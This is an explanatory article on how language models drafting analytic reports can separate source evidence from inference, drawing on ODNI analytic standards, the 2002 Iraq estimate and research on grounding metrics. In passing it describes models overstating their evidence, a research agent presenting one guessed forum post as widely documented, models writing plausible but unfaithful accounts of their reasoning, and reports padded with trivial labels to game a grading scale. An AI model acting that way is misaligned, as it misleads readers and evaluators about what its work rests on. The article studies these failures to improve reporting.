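# Training AI analysts to separate observed evidence from inferred conclusions

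## What it means to separate evidence from inference

An analytic report contains evidence and the writer's interpretation of it. The evidence is what the writer read, counted or measured, and the rest is what the writer assumed or worked out. Separating the two means writing so that readers can tell which is which in every sentence and judge the conclusions accordingly. Intelligence officers, security teams, financial analysts and researchers have always had to do this in their own reports. They now hand some of the drafting to language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

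### How a model writes a report

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text in front of it, and software picks one of the likely ones. For a report, that text includes the prompt (the user's instructions), any documents retrieved by search, the results of tools such as a calculator or an image counter, and the part of the report already written. What the model learned in training is stored outside that text, in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusted), and affects every word it writes.

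The same procedure therefore produces sentences copied from a document, sentences recalled from training and sentences that merely fill a gap, and nothing in it makes them sound different. English grammar does not require writers to mark how they know something, either. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports this effect in answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM gave in mid-2025 to questions about 300 documents on the US litigation over TikTok. Of 40 answers, 12 contained unsupported material, though the sample was small and one person annotated it. In one typical error, an answer presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Most of the errors did not involve invented names or figures.

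### The depot example

The following case is invented. A user asks a model what an army is doing at a supply depot. A search returns a news article that quotes an official as saying that a military exercise starts in June. An image-analysis tool returns two counts from satellite photographs: 4 trucks on 10 April and 14 on 3 May. Together with the user's request, this is the *source record*: everything that the user gave the model, that the model retrieved, or that a tool returned to it during the task. The model then drafts a report:

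> The depot held 4 trucks on 10 April and 14 on 3 May. An exercise starts in June. The depot supplies the units taking part. The army is stockpiling for the exercise.

All four sentences are flat assertions, and each has a different standing.

The truck counts are an *observation*, a statement whose content is in the source record. Other counts, log lines and tool results are observations too. The label means only that the content is in the record. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which sorts the entries of a personal archive into types, treats an observation as somebody's report of having observed something, and that report may still be wrong.

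The sentence about June should be an *attributed statement*, which reports that a source said something without asserting that it is true. The record supports "an official said that an exercise starts in June", but the draft omits the official and states the date as fact.

The sentence linking the depot to the units taking part is an *assumption*, something the writer takes as true to frame or support an argument, without evidence in the source record. The last sentence is an *inference*, a conclusion the writer draws from observations and assumptions. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), uses similar definitions but calls an inference a "judgment".

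The conclusion also depends on an assumption the draft never states, that the trucks are bringing goods in. If they are hauling stock away or waiting for repair, the first three sentences can all be true and the fourth false. An unstated assumption that a conclusion needs is a *hidden premise*. Onderková (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, traces many hidden premises to the task itself. A request leaves part of the context open, and the model fills it with assumptions that nobody requested or sees.

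*Provenance* is the record of where a statement came from and what happened to it on the way. For the figure 14, it would list the photograph, its date, the tool and the tool's output. Wording alone cannot establish provenance, because a user can type "satellite tool: 14 trucks" as easily as a tool can return it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the origin stated in a text, the origin implied by the text's position in the conversation, and the origin established from outside the text, for example by a cryptographic check on the tool's output.

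*Mislabelling* means presenting an inference or assumption as an observation, or the reverse. The draft does this by giving everything the same form. A better version needs no codes or colours:

> An automated count of trucks in satellite photographs gives 4 at the depot on 10 April and 14 on 3 May. An official quoted in the press says an exercise starts in June. We do not know which units the depot supplies. We assume that they include those taking part, and that the trucks are bringing goods in. If so, the army is probably stockpiling for the exercise.

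Phrases such as "an automated count gives", "says", "we assume" and "if so" serve as the labels. Professional writers use such phrases often. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) counted 395 "as of" dates and 413 attribution phrases in the human-written disaster reports it examined.

### Separation, truth and calibration

A conclusion can be true and still be mislabelled as an observation. Even if the army really is stockpiling, a report should not state that "satellite photographs show the army stockpiling", because the photographs show trucks. Readers will think the evidence is stronger than it is, and if they learn that half the trucks had broken down, they will see no reason to reconsider. A correctly labelled observation can also be wrong. If the tool mistook a tarpaulin for a truck, "an automated count gives 14" is correctly labelled even though the depot held 13 trucks.

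*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gives a purer case. A research agent (a model that searches and reads on its own) reports that the fictional town of Veramoor dates from 1204 and that multiple sources document this widely. Every page it found does give that date, but the citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Even if the date is right, the report misstates the evidence for it.

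This problem can also arise when the sources are good. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 14,922 explanations of unusual days in students' phone-sensor and mood data. The models often described the change correctly but then added a cause, such as stress or social withdrawal, that the data could not support. The paper calls this epistemic overreach and notes that a claim can overreach without being false. Giving the models more data did not reliably reduce overreach. Telling them to stay within the data helped, but did not eliminate it. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that a historical report can pass a citation check, with real books and the quoted sentences on the right pages, and still present a one-sided selection as a settled reading.

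Calibration is also distinct from separating evidence from inference. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Words like "probably" express how likely a claim is, but not what the claim is based on. "The army is probably stockpiling" could be based on two truck counts, a leaked order, or what armies generally do before exercises.

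*Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay Sherman Kent based on his years of work on US national intelligence estimates, describes an officer briefing on a photographed airfield. The officer states the length of the runway as fact. He then says the field is "almost certainly" military, which Kent puts at about 90 per cent. The evidence for this is good, since only military aircraft are parked there and the support area looks like those of known bases. The officer adds that the country will "probably" lengthen the runways one day, for which there is almost no evidence. The hedges indicate which estimate is more likely, but the audience needs Kent's explanation to learn that one rests on parked aircraft and the other on little more than the logic of the situation.

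Two identical probabilities can rest on different amounts of evidence. Suppose an observer tosses a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every possible bias equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the observer should give the next toss a probability of heads of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.5 after one head in two tosses (2/4) and also after twenty heads in forty (21/42). If the coin then lands heads once more, the first estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.60, while the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

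*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this set-up to test nine open-weight models, measuring how many new tosses it took to balance 64 past ones. An ideal observer would need 64. The models needed 20 to 53 when the text listed the outcomes one by one, and 9 to 151 when it only summarised the counts. When a reasoning step first wrote out the counts, they needed 58 to 67 with either kind of text. This is a reason for a report to state the evidence next to the probability.

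Linguists also separate how a speaker knows something from how committed the speaker is to it. Turkish past-tense endings are closely tied to the first, and *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) uses a framework that treats the two as separate quantities. With language models, the confidence expressed in words is only a rough guide to the confidence measurable in the model's internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares verbal confidence to a channel that loses part of the signal. A hedge may therefore misstate the model's confidence, and a report can correctly label every sentence as evidence or inference and still get the probabilities badly wrong.

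### Borderline cases

Most reports paraphrase their sources, and a paraphrase can add claims without anyone noticing. If a source counts 14 trucks, "more than a dozen trucks" adds nothing, but "a convoy of 14 trucks" adds that they travelled together. Writing that an official "confirmed" the June date, when the official only stated it, adds that the date is correct. To test a paraphrase, an analyst can ask whether someone with only the source record would have to accept the new wording. If not, the extra part is an inference.

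People do not always agree on how a statement relates to its source. For *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), graduate students traced some 5,200 sentences to their sources and classified each link as quotation, compression (paraphrase or summary), inference or other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.60 to 0.74 on which source sentences lay behind a statement, but only 0.49 to 0.62 on the kind of link.

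An analyst can reasonably treat a total or difference as an observation if the report shows the calculation. The record lists 4 trucks in April and 14 later, and anyone can check that the difference is 10. But the wording of the result can add an inference. "Ten trucks arrived" does not follow, because all four of the April trucks may have left and 14 others come. "Truck traffic rose by 250 per cent" presents a difference between two days as a trend. Adding up a table can also bring in assumptions. If two photographs cover overlapping parts of the depot, for example, their sum may count some trucks twice.

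**Facts recalled from training.** A model asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris" whether the document in front of it is about France or Canada. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied what models report when they are then asked where their answer came from. The experiments altered the internal state that four open models keep for text they have already processed. Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed the reported source. Copying in the state of an identically worded question and answer from another run changed it in every eligible case. The model's account of its source therefore depends on a trace left when it answered, not on rereading the document. The paper does not claim that such accounts are accurate in general.

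Outside tests also have trouble separating what a document contributed from what the model already knew. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) finds that existing attribution methods perform close to chance at this when the two overlap. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of nine open models to detect whether a supplied document had been part of their training data. Adding the generated text barely improved detection. However, this method does not show which source a particular sentence came from.

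An observation is a statement whose content is in the source record, which anyone can check without examining the model's internals. For labelling, how the model arrived at the statement matters less than whether the record supports it. If the document contains the statement that Paris is the capital of France, "Paris" is an observation, even if the model would have written it anyway. The same answer is still correct if the document is about Ottawa, but it is then an assumption relative to the record. Many papers use "faithfulness" both for this kind of source support and for whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer.

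A report cannot flag everything the model recalls, such as the fact that June follows May. It should flag the recalled facts that would undermine the conclusion if they were wrong. The model can also look these facts up, which adds them to the record.

**A source that reports an inference.** Suppose the search had also returned an article in which a regional analyst concludes that the army is building up stocks. The article is evidence that the analyst said this, but the conclusion is still an inference. The article may not give the grounds for it, and the analyst may have relied on the same two photographs. In that case, writing "Reporting confirms the build-up" would count the photographs twice.

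Jiao and colleagues also distinguish testimony, which comes from a source who established the fact directly, from hearsay, which has passed through someone who did not. The official in the depot example gave testimony if they set the date themselves, and hearsay if they were repeating what a colleague said. Under the paper's rules, a writer may assert what direct or verified evidence shows, attribute a first-hand report, hedge a relayed one and mark an inference as an inference. Some models cannot yet apply the distinction between first-hand and relayed reports. Given chains of up to six steps, with each link spelled out, GPT-4o-mini classed 41 of 60 relayed reports as first-hand, although four of the twelve models tested made no mistakes.

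### The objection that all observation is interpretation

Many philosophers of science would doubt that evidence can be separated from inference, because nobody observes without interpreting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) points out that a thermometer reading is evidence of a patient's temperature only if certain theoretical claims about thermometers hold, whether or not the person reading it has ever thought about them. The choice of words brings in more theory. An investigator who sees a feverish patient might report red spots, measles symptoms or measles.

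The truck count can be analyzed the same way. The tool receives a pattern of light and dark. Labeling that pattern "vehicle-sized objects", then "trucks", then "supply trucks" adds an inference each time. On this view, the report's observation is an inference that the tool made earlier.

Most of this is true, but it weakens the distinction less than it appears to. Kosso (1998) points out in *Observation* that the theories behind an observation need not include the theory under test. The tool's standard for what a truck looks like from above doesn't depend on the idea that the army is stockpiling, and the tool could just as well have returned 4 again in May. People who disagree about the theory can also agree on the reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier reported the same water levels in the same gas test, though Priestley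 thought they measured phlogiston and Lavoisier came to think they measured oxygen. *Theory and Observation in the Philosophy of Science* reviews the main arguments against the distinction and finds them inconclusive. It concludes that they show, at most, that the distinction cannot depend on observation being free of theory.

An analyst's report needs to separate observation from inference only relative to a fixed source record. If the record includes a tool's count of "14 trucks" in a set of photographs, that count is an observation, however much interpretation went into it, while "stockpiling" is an inference. If the record holds only the photographs and the model counts the trucks itself, the report should say so, because the number is then the model's own interpretation of them.

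A reader who doubts the count can still redo it if the analyst has kept the right records. The philosopher Nora Boyd, whose view the encyclopedia describes, proposes keeping data together with details of their origin and of the assumptions made in processing them, so that a later user can go back and redo the steps. At the depot, that means storing the photographs and the name of the tool alongside the number 14.

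A drawback of this reply is that it defines an observation relative to a record, and someone chose that record. Two photographs taken about three weeks apart may be the only ones that exist, or they may have been picked because they best fit the story. Labelling sentences as observation or inference won't show which is true.

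## The rules intelligence analysts work under

Since 2007, US intelligence agencies have had written standards for separating evidence from inference. They are set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which applies to every analytic report the agencies produce. The current version dates from January 2015. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has since amended it twice, to make its ombuds office independent and to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards.

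### What Directive 203 requires

Analysts must be objective, keep political preferences out of their judgments, deliver on time and draw on all the available intelligence. Their reports must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards (tradecraft is the agencies' word for professional method). A report should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty of its main judgments;
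3. distinguish the underlying intelligence from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternative explanations;
5. address what matters to its readers, including the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain whether its judgments have changed since earlier reports;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use charts, maps and other visual material where they help.

In Standard 3, "judgments" are inferences. Analysts do not have to list every assumption behind a judgment, but they should state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information. They should also explain what it would mean for the judgment if the assumption proved wrong. Where appropriate, they should name indicators, which are developments that would change the judgment if detected.

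In the depot report, the assumption that the trucks are bringing goods in is a linchpin. The assumption that the depot supplies the units in the exercise bridges a gap. The improved draft states both but stops there. To meet Standard 3 in full, it would need something like this:

> We assume the trucks are bringing goods in. If they are taking stock away, the rise from 4 to 14 is not evidence of stockpiling, and we have no other evidence of it. We would withdraw the judgment if photographs showed loaded trucks leaving the depot.

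The linchpin test keeps reports readable, but analysts can only apply it to assumptions they have noticed. Standard 4 helps them notice others by having them consider alternative explanations. An analyst who asks what else could explain 14 trucks at a depot will soon think of removals and repairs, and will then see that the argument needs a premise that rules them out.

ODNI doesn't require a set phrase for introducing an assumption, but analysts must take their words for likelihood from a fixed scale. "Likely" and "probably" mean 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99. Kent's briefing officer, who put the odds that an airfield was military at about 90 per cent and called it "almost certainly" military, would now have to say "very likely".

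Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgment is. They may not state both in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the army is probably stockpiling" breaks this rule, because a reader could take "high confidence" to mean that stockpiling is very likely.

Analysts also have to include their inferences. Under Standard 8, they should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a report that gave only the truck counts would not comply, even if it mislabeled nothing.

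### What Directive 206 adds on sources

Readers can check an observation only if they can find out where it came from. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), or Directive 206, therefore requires source citations in the reports it covers. Each agency, in consultation with ODNI, decides which reports are covered, according to *Show Your Work* in the newsletter pangearesearch. A related directive, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), adds that the sourcing should let readers discover and retrieve the sources.

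Analysts add two kinds of description to their citations. A source descriptor covers whatever affects the quality of one source, such as its age, its access to the facts, its motives or the possibility of deception. A source summary statement assesses all the sources together and explains which ones matter most to the main judgments. For the depot, the summary might read: "This judgment rests mainly on automated counts from two days, three weeks apart. One press report gives the date of the exercise."

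Even correct citations cannot replace the labels that Standard 3 requires, because an analyst can attach them to an inference.

In December 2024 the agencies received ICS 206-01, a more detailed standard for citing public and commercial information. It covers text from generative AI. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a software vendor's guide, reproduces a sample descriptor that names the AI platform and quotes the whole prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. Readers can learn from such a descriptor that a model wrote the text, but not which sentences came from National Geographic, which came from the model's training and which the model inferred. Running the prompt again may not help, since the model can produce a different text each time.

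The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps a public index of the directives, which lists no revision of Directive 203 or 206 in 2025 or 2026. But the index omits the earlier amendments to Directive 203, so it could be missing a recent one.

### Layering in the 2002 Iraq estimate

Congress asked for these standards in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The law followed inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001 and into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. It called for reviews of whether reports "properly distinguish between underlying intelligence and the assumptions and judgments of analysts" (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*).

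In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, on Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Senate Intelligence Committee staff later compared the estimate with the intelligence behind it and interviewed more than 200 people. The committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that the estimate "portrayed what intelligence analysts thought and assessed as what they knew", and that most of its major key judgments overstated the intelligence or were not supported by it.

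One cause was what the committee called *layering*, or building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments without substantial new reporting. The committee considered layering legitimate and often useful. It goes wrong when analysts do not carry the uncertainty of the earlier judgments into the new one.

The judgment on Iraq's chemical weapons began with intelligence reports in the spring of 2002 of a tanker truck at a small, secured ammunition store in the al Musayyib barracks, a Republican Guard site. Analysts identified the truck as a decontamination vehicle that Iraq's chemical programme had used before the 1991 Gulf War. Cargo trucks came and went, and later someone levelled the ground around the store. Iraqi officials had also stalled UN inspectors at the barracks in 1997. The agencies judged that Iraq was possibly moving chemical munitions.

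All of this had innocent explanations. A State Department analyst told the committee that such a vehicle could also be a water truck for fire safety, which sites storing ordinary munitions need too. Levelling the ground is a common fire precaution. The committee received no other intelligence from before the estimate that confirmed the cargo was chemical.

The agencies then inferred new production from the suspected movement. A CIA analyst told the committee that if Iraq was moving chemical munitions, it must have made the agents to fill them. That follows only if the munitions were not left over from before 1991. But the agencies believed that Iraq had kept some old stock, and UN inspectors had found in 1998 that its old mustard agent was still usable. The estimate nevertheless stated that Iraq had resumed producing mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX. Analysts chose these four because Iraq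 had made them before and, they judged, still could. Seven intelligence reports alleged renewed production, but analysts did not consider them highly reliable and said they had not based the judgment on them.

The agencies inferred a larger stockpile from new production. In 2000 they had put it at 100 metric tons or less. In the 2002 estimate they put it at 100 tons or more, possibly as much as 500, with much of it "added in the last year". They raised the figure largely because of the activity at al Musayyib, although no report directly showed that the stockpile had grown.

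The key judgments at the front of the estimate left out the remaining doubt. In 2000 the agencies had written "We believe that Iraq has chemical agent", but in 2002 they wrote "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Analysts from several agencies later told the committee that "we judge" would have reflected their views more accurately.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much uncertainty a chain like this can hide. Suppose analysts think it 70 per cent likely that the cargo is chemical, 70 per cent likely that Iraq has resumed production if it is, and 70 per cent likely that the stockpile has grown a lot if production has resumed. Each step counts as "likely" on ODNI's present scale. The probability that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, which the scale calls "unlikely". The stockpile could also have grown for some other reason, so 34 per cent is a minimum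 for the conclusion. But someone who reads "likely" at the last step can't tell that it depends on the other two. Uncertainty can compound in the same way when a language model reasons in steps.

Analysts had other evidence besides the tanker truck. Iraq had failed to account for more than 1,500 metric tons of chemical precursors and over 550 shells filled with mustard agent. The committee accepted that analysts could reasonably have concluded from such gaps that Iraq might have kept some of its old weapons. The agencies also began the stockpile judgment by admitting that they had "little specific information", and they explained the figure of 500 tons in a footnote. The key judgments did not direct readers to these explanations.

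A written rule might not have prevented the failure. The committee pointed out that Kent had urged analysts to separate knowledge from judgment as early as 1964. The agencies also had standard ways to challenge assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the opposite case, but did not use them. The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration.

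Some scholars reviewed by Marcoci and colleagues put more of the blame on politics. They cite an exchange about "Curve Ball", the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. When an official who had met Curve Ball questioned his credibility, a CIA manager replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curve Ball had said. Better labels would not have changed that manager's mind, but they might have helped other readers see that the claim depended largely on one doubtful source.

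### Testing the standards on human raters

ODNI grades finished reports to see whether analysts follow the standards. Its evaluators use a four-level scale, from Poor to Excellent, for nearly all of the nine standards. Two evaluators agree on the ratings and a third checks them. The grading works only if different people understand the standards in roughly the same way.

Marcoci and colleagues tested this in two experiments with postgraduate students in London. The students used eight of the nine standards to rate reports on logic problems that could be solved from the information supplied. The researchers left out Standard 7 because the reports had no earlier versions. In the first experiment, the students had about 30 minutes to study the scale and then rated up to two reports each. In the second, different students also spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on ratings for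 a practice report. Each student then rated one new report alone.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares differences between ratings of the same report with the variation across all ratings. A value near 1 means close agreement, and one near 0 means almost none. They counted values below 0.40 as poor and above 0.60 as good.

| | Without group practice | With group practice |
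|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 36 |
| Reports | 27 | 13 |
| Agreement, all standards weighted equally | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.33 to 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.89 |
| Agreement, some standards weighted more | about 0 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with experts' ratings, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |

The 0.61 for agreement comes from the ten reports that had three raters. Practice seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. Both confidence intervals for equal weights include zero, and they overlap for most of their length. The second experiment also used fewer reports, and the measure of agreement depends partly on how much the reports differ in quality. A simpler comparison without that problem is the average difference between two students rating the same report, which was 5.4 points without practice and 4.1 with it, on a scale of 0 to 24.

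Students became more consistent in rating uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visual material, but not in rating whether a report properly distinguished intelligence from assumptions and judgments (Standard 3). Practice made a negligible difference to the reliability of a single rater, and the researchers advised against leaving any assessment to one person.

These were students, not intelligence officers, and the "experts" were members of the research team. Real reports are also harder to rate. In a logic problem, all the evidence is on the page, so a rater can work out which assumptions the argument depends on. A rater of the Iraq estimate would have had to know that decontamination vehicles are also used around ordinary munitions.

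Tim van Gelder, who worked on the same research project, argues that the scale may reward the wrong thing. To rate a report on Standard 3, evaluators have to work out what the report assumes, which is hard. Tired or bored evaluators may instead look for signs that the writer has made some distinction, and give more points when they find more signs. Van Gelder bases this concern on a later study by the project, in which raters said the scale encouraged box-ticking.

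The depot report's writer could easily exploit this by adding "we assume that the photographs carry the right dates" and "we assume that the official was quoted correctly". The report would then label more assumptions but still leave the most important one, about which way the goods are moving, unstated. A language model that grades reports could miss the omission, as a tired evaluator could.

Van Gelder also criticizes the scale's design. Some standards combine separate tasks, such as describing sources and describing methods. Others overlap, since weighing alternatives is often part of arguing logically. The scale has no rule for combining the ratings, and simple addition would treat a missing chart as seriously as a failure of logic. With eight standards worth three points each, a report that failed Standard 3 completely could still score 21 out of 24. One remedy is to set minimum levels,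 so that a report can count as excellent only if its reasoning is excellent.

Defenders of the standards reply that ODNI's procedure already deals with some of this. Its evaluators work together, and all analysts take a basic course built around the standards. Marcoci and colleagues expect both to make ratings more consistent than their students' were. Robert Cardillo, a former senior ODNI official whom they quote, credits the directive with bringing rigour to the agencies' work and holding analysts and managers accountable. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues for extending the standards to Army units in the field, where some officers think there is no time for them. It says that analysts under pressure rely on intuition, and that tradecraft helps to counter its biases.

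Critics answer that the standards are common sense and that most analysts followed them before they were written down. The low agreement among untrained students counts against the first claim, because people should not need practice to agree about common sense. A more serious objection is that nobody has shown that reports that meet the standards contain better predictions. Marcoci and colleagues left that question for later work and concluded only that the directive has brought improvements "at the margins".

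The objection matters less for Standard 3 than for the others. Labelling the assumption about the trucks lets readers see what the stockpiling judgment depends on, but it does not make the judgment more accurate. The most relevant test would therefore be whether the label helps readers assess the conclusion, which neither experiment measured.

### Reports that a model drafts

Directive 203 has no separate rule for AI. Its standards apply to each analytic product, and the head of each agency must ensure that the agency's reports meet them, whether a person or a model wrote the draft. But ODNI wrote Standard 3 with human analysts' assumptions in mind. If a model drafts the depot report, the idea that the trucks are bringing goods in may be an assumption that no analyst made, and the analyst responsible for the report has to find it before they can state it.

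Several intelligence practitioners have discussed the effects of such tools in articles from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI can summarise, find patterns and generate hypotheses but cannot think. Pfaff considers the core of analysts' work to be "sensemaking", which includes weighing competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. As support, Pfaff notes that a language model, if asked, will respond that it cannot generate new knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of its abilities may repeat what people have written about models. Under Standard 3, a hypothesis that a model generates is an inference and needs a label, whether or not the model was thinking.

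In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot attend another government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. An analyst who gives part of the interpreting to a model delegates it again. This puts the policymaker two steps from the evidence and makes it even more important for the report to separate evidence from interpretation.

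In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is quick to produce and easy to read. Over time, this makes it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or hold back from a conclusion. The damage rarely appears as an immediate error. If this is right, grading finished reports will not be enough, because a fluent report with the right phrases could score well even as its author understood less and less of the argument.

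Others expect AI to make analysts' reasoning easier to inspect. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished reports have to be short, so they usually leave out the hypotheses analysts considered and the source biases they weighed. With AI tools, analysts could record each step and deliver a searchable log instead of a summary. Such a log for the Iraq estimate could have let a reader trace the 500 tons back to the tanker truck. But the log would have to record the steps that actually led to the judgment, and a model can instead write a plausible list of steps after reaching its conclusion.

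## Checking each sentence against its source

ODNI's evaluators grade whole reports. Checking every sentence is much slower, because a long research report can contain hundreds of claims and an expert may need hours to check a single claim. Researchers have therefore automated a narrower test of whether each sentence's source supports it. They mostly apply it to *deep research systems*, in which one or more models search the web, read what they find and write a long cited report.

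### How the check works

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version of this check. A language model splits the report into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself, and lists the web addresses cited for each one. A program downloads those pages. A *judge model* (a language model that grades another model's output) then compares each claim with the text of the pages and marks it as supported, contradicted or insufficiently evidenced.

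For the depot report, the judge would compare "the depot held 14 trucks on 3 May" with the tool's output and mark it supported. If the output gave 12 trucks, the judge would mark the claim contradicted. The judge would mark "The depot supplies the units taking part" insufficiently evidenced, because the source record neither supports nor contradicts it.

A small classifier trained only to estimate whether one text implies another can replace the judge at lower cost. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, used such a classifier and counted a claim as supported if the classifier gave it a probability of 0.5 or more. Moving the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the scores but not the study's conclusions.

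Splitting a sentence into claims can remove the labels that separate evidence from inference. "We assume that the trucks are bringing goods in" may become "the trucks are bringing goods in", and the judge then grades an assertion that the report never made. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, therefore keep each claim's confidence, scope and qualifications when they extract it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, instead check each sentence whole and fail it if any part lacks support.

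It can also be unclear which claims a citation covers. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built software for this in *Cited but Not Verified*. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the depot draft cited the news article after its third sentence, the software would treat the article as the source for both the June date and the depot's link to the units.

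*CompareDR* (2026) instructs the judge to decide separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does, so a correct fact with the wrong citation fails only the first test. The judge can also mark a claim as partly supported, and must not fill in missing premises. For systems made up of several models, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) also compares the report with the notes the models passed on, to find which model introduced an error.

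### Two scores

Chen and colleagues calculate two scores from the judge's labels:

- **Citation faithfulness** = supported claims ÷ claims with a citation
- **Groundedness** = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose a report contains 40 claims, 25 of them with citations, and the judge finds that the sources support 20 of those 25. Citation faithfulness is 20/25, or 80 per cent. If none of the 15 uncited claims has support, groundedness is 20/40, or 50 per cent.

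An evaluator could also check the uncited claims against the rest of the source record. If it supported 6 of the 15, groundedness would rise to 26/40, or 65 per cent, while citation faithfulness would stay at 80 per cent. But Chen and colleagues give their judge only the pages cited for each claim, so an uncited claim cannot pass. Under that method, groundedness is citation faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims that have citations, here 0.80 × 25/40. A low groundedness score may therefore reflect a lack of citations rather than fabricated claims.

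Neither score measures what a report leaves out. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model can get a nearly perfect support score by stating one safe fact and omitting everything else. A depot report containing only one correctly cited truck count would score 100 per cent on both measures. Evaluators therefore also need to measure coverage. Chaganti, for example, multiplies citation faithfulness by the share of the relevant sources that the report cites.

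A high score doesn't establish that the sources are right, or that the model actually used them when it wrote the sentence.

### Measuring mislabelling

These scores can penalise a report for separating evidence from inference. The first depot draft made four flat assertions. A judge would pass the truck counts, and probably the June date because it appears in the article, so groundedness would be 2/4, or 50 per cent. Leaving aside its sentence about what is unknown, the improved draft contains five claims: the counts, the official's statement, two labelled assumptions and a labelled conclusion. Only the first two are in the source record, so groundedness falls to 2/5, or 40 per cent. Citation faithfulness also falls if the writer cites the photographs next to the conclusion to show what it is based on.

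The opposite error is not penalized. Suppose the record again includes the regional analyst's article, and the report states "The army is building up stocks" and cites the article. A judge will find matching words and may well accept the analyst's inference as a fact.

*GRACE* (2026) uses a broader definition of grounding, which includes any inference that follows from the supplied passage alone. "The May count was ten higher than the April count" would pass, but "The army is stockpiling" would still fail because it relies on a premise the passage doesn't state. An inference that passes counts as grounded whether or not the writer labelled it as an inference.

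To measure mislabelling, an evaluator has to compare how a sentence presents its content with what the source record contains:

| | Content is in the source record | Content is not in the source record |
|---|---|---|
| **Presented as an observation** | Correct | Mislabelled: an inference or assumption looks like evidence |
| **Presented as an inference or assumption** | Mislabelled: evidence looks like the writer's opinion | Correct |

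Something that a person in the record claims or concludes counts as "in the source record" only if the sentence attributes it to them.

The **mislabelling rate**, a measure devised for this reference, is the number of mislabelled claims divided by the total number of claims. It is 3/4, or 75 per cent, for the first depot draft, because only the truck counts are presented correctly. For the improved draft it is zero.

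Two reports with the same usual scores can have different mislabelling rates. In the 40-claim example, suppose two writers both present the 20 supported claims as observations, but one labels all 20 unsupported claims as inferences or assumptions and the other states them all as facts. Both reports score 80 per cent for citation faithfulness and 50 per cent for groundedness, but the first has a mislabelling rate of 0 per cent and the second has a rate of 50 per cent.

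Evaluators should also report the two kinds of mislabelling separately. Calling the truck count an assumption weakens the report unnecessarily, but calling stockpiling a fact can mislead a reader into acting on an inference.

The mislabelling rate misses hidden premises, because there is no sentence to classify. A report can also easily score zero by drawing no conclusions. Some wording is hard to classify. For example, "the photographs indicate a build-up" could be meant as a description or an inference.

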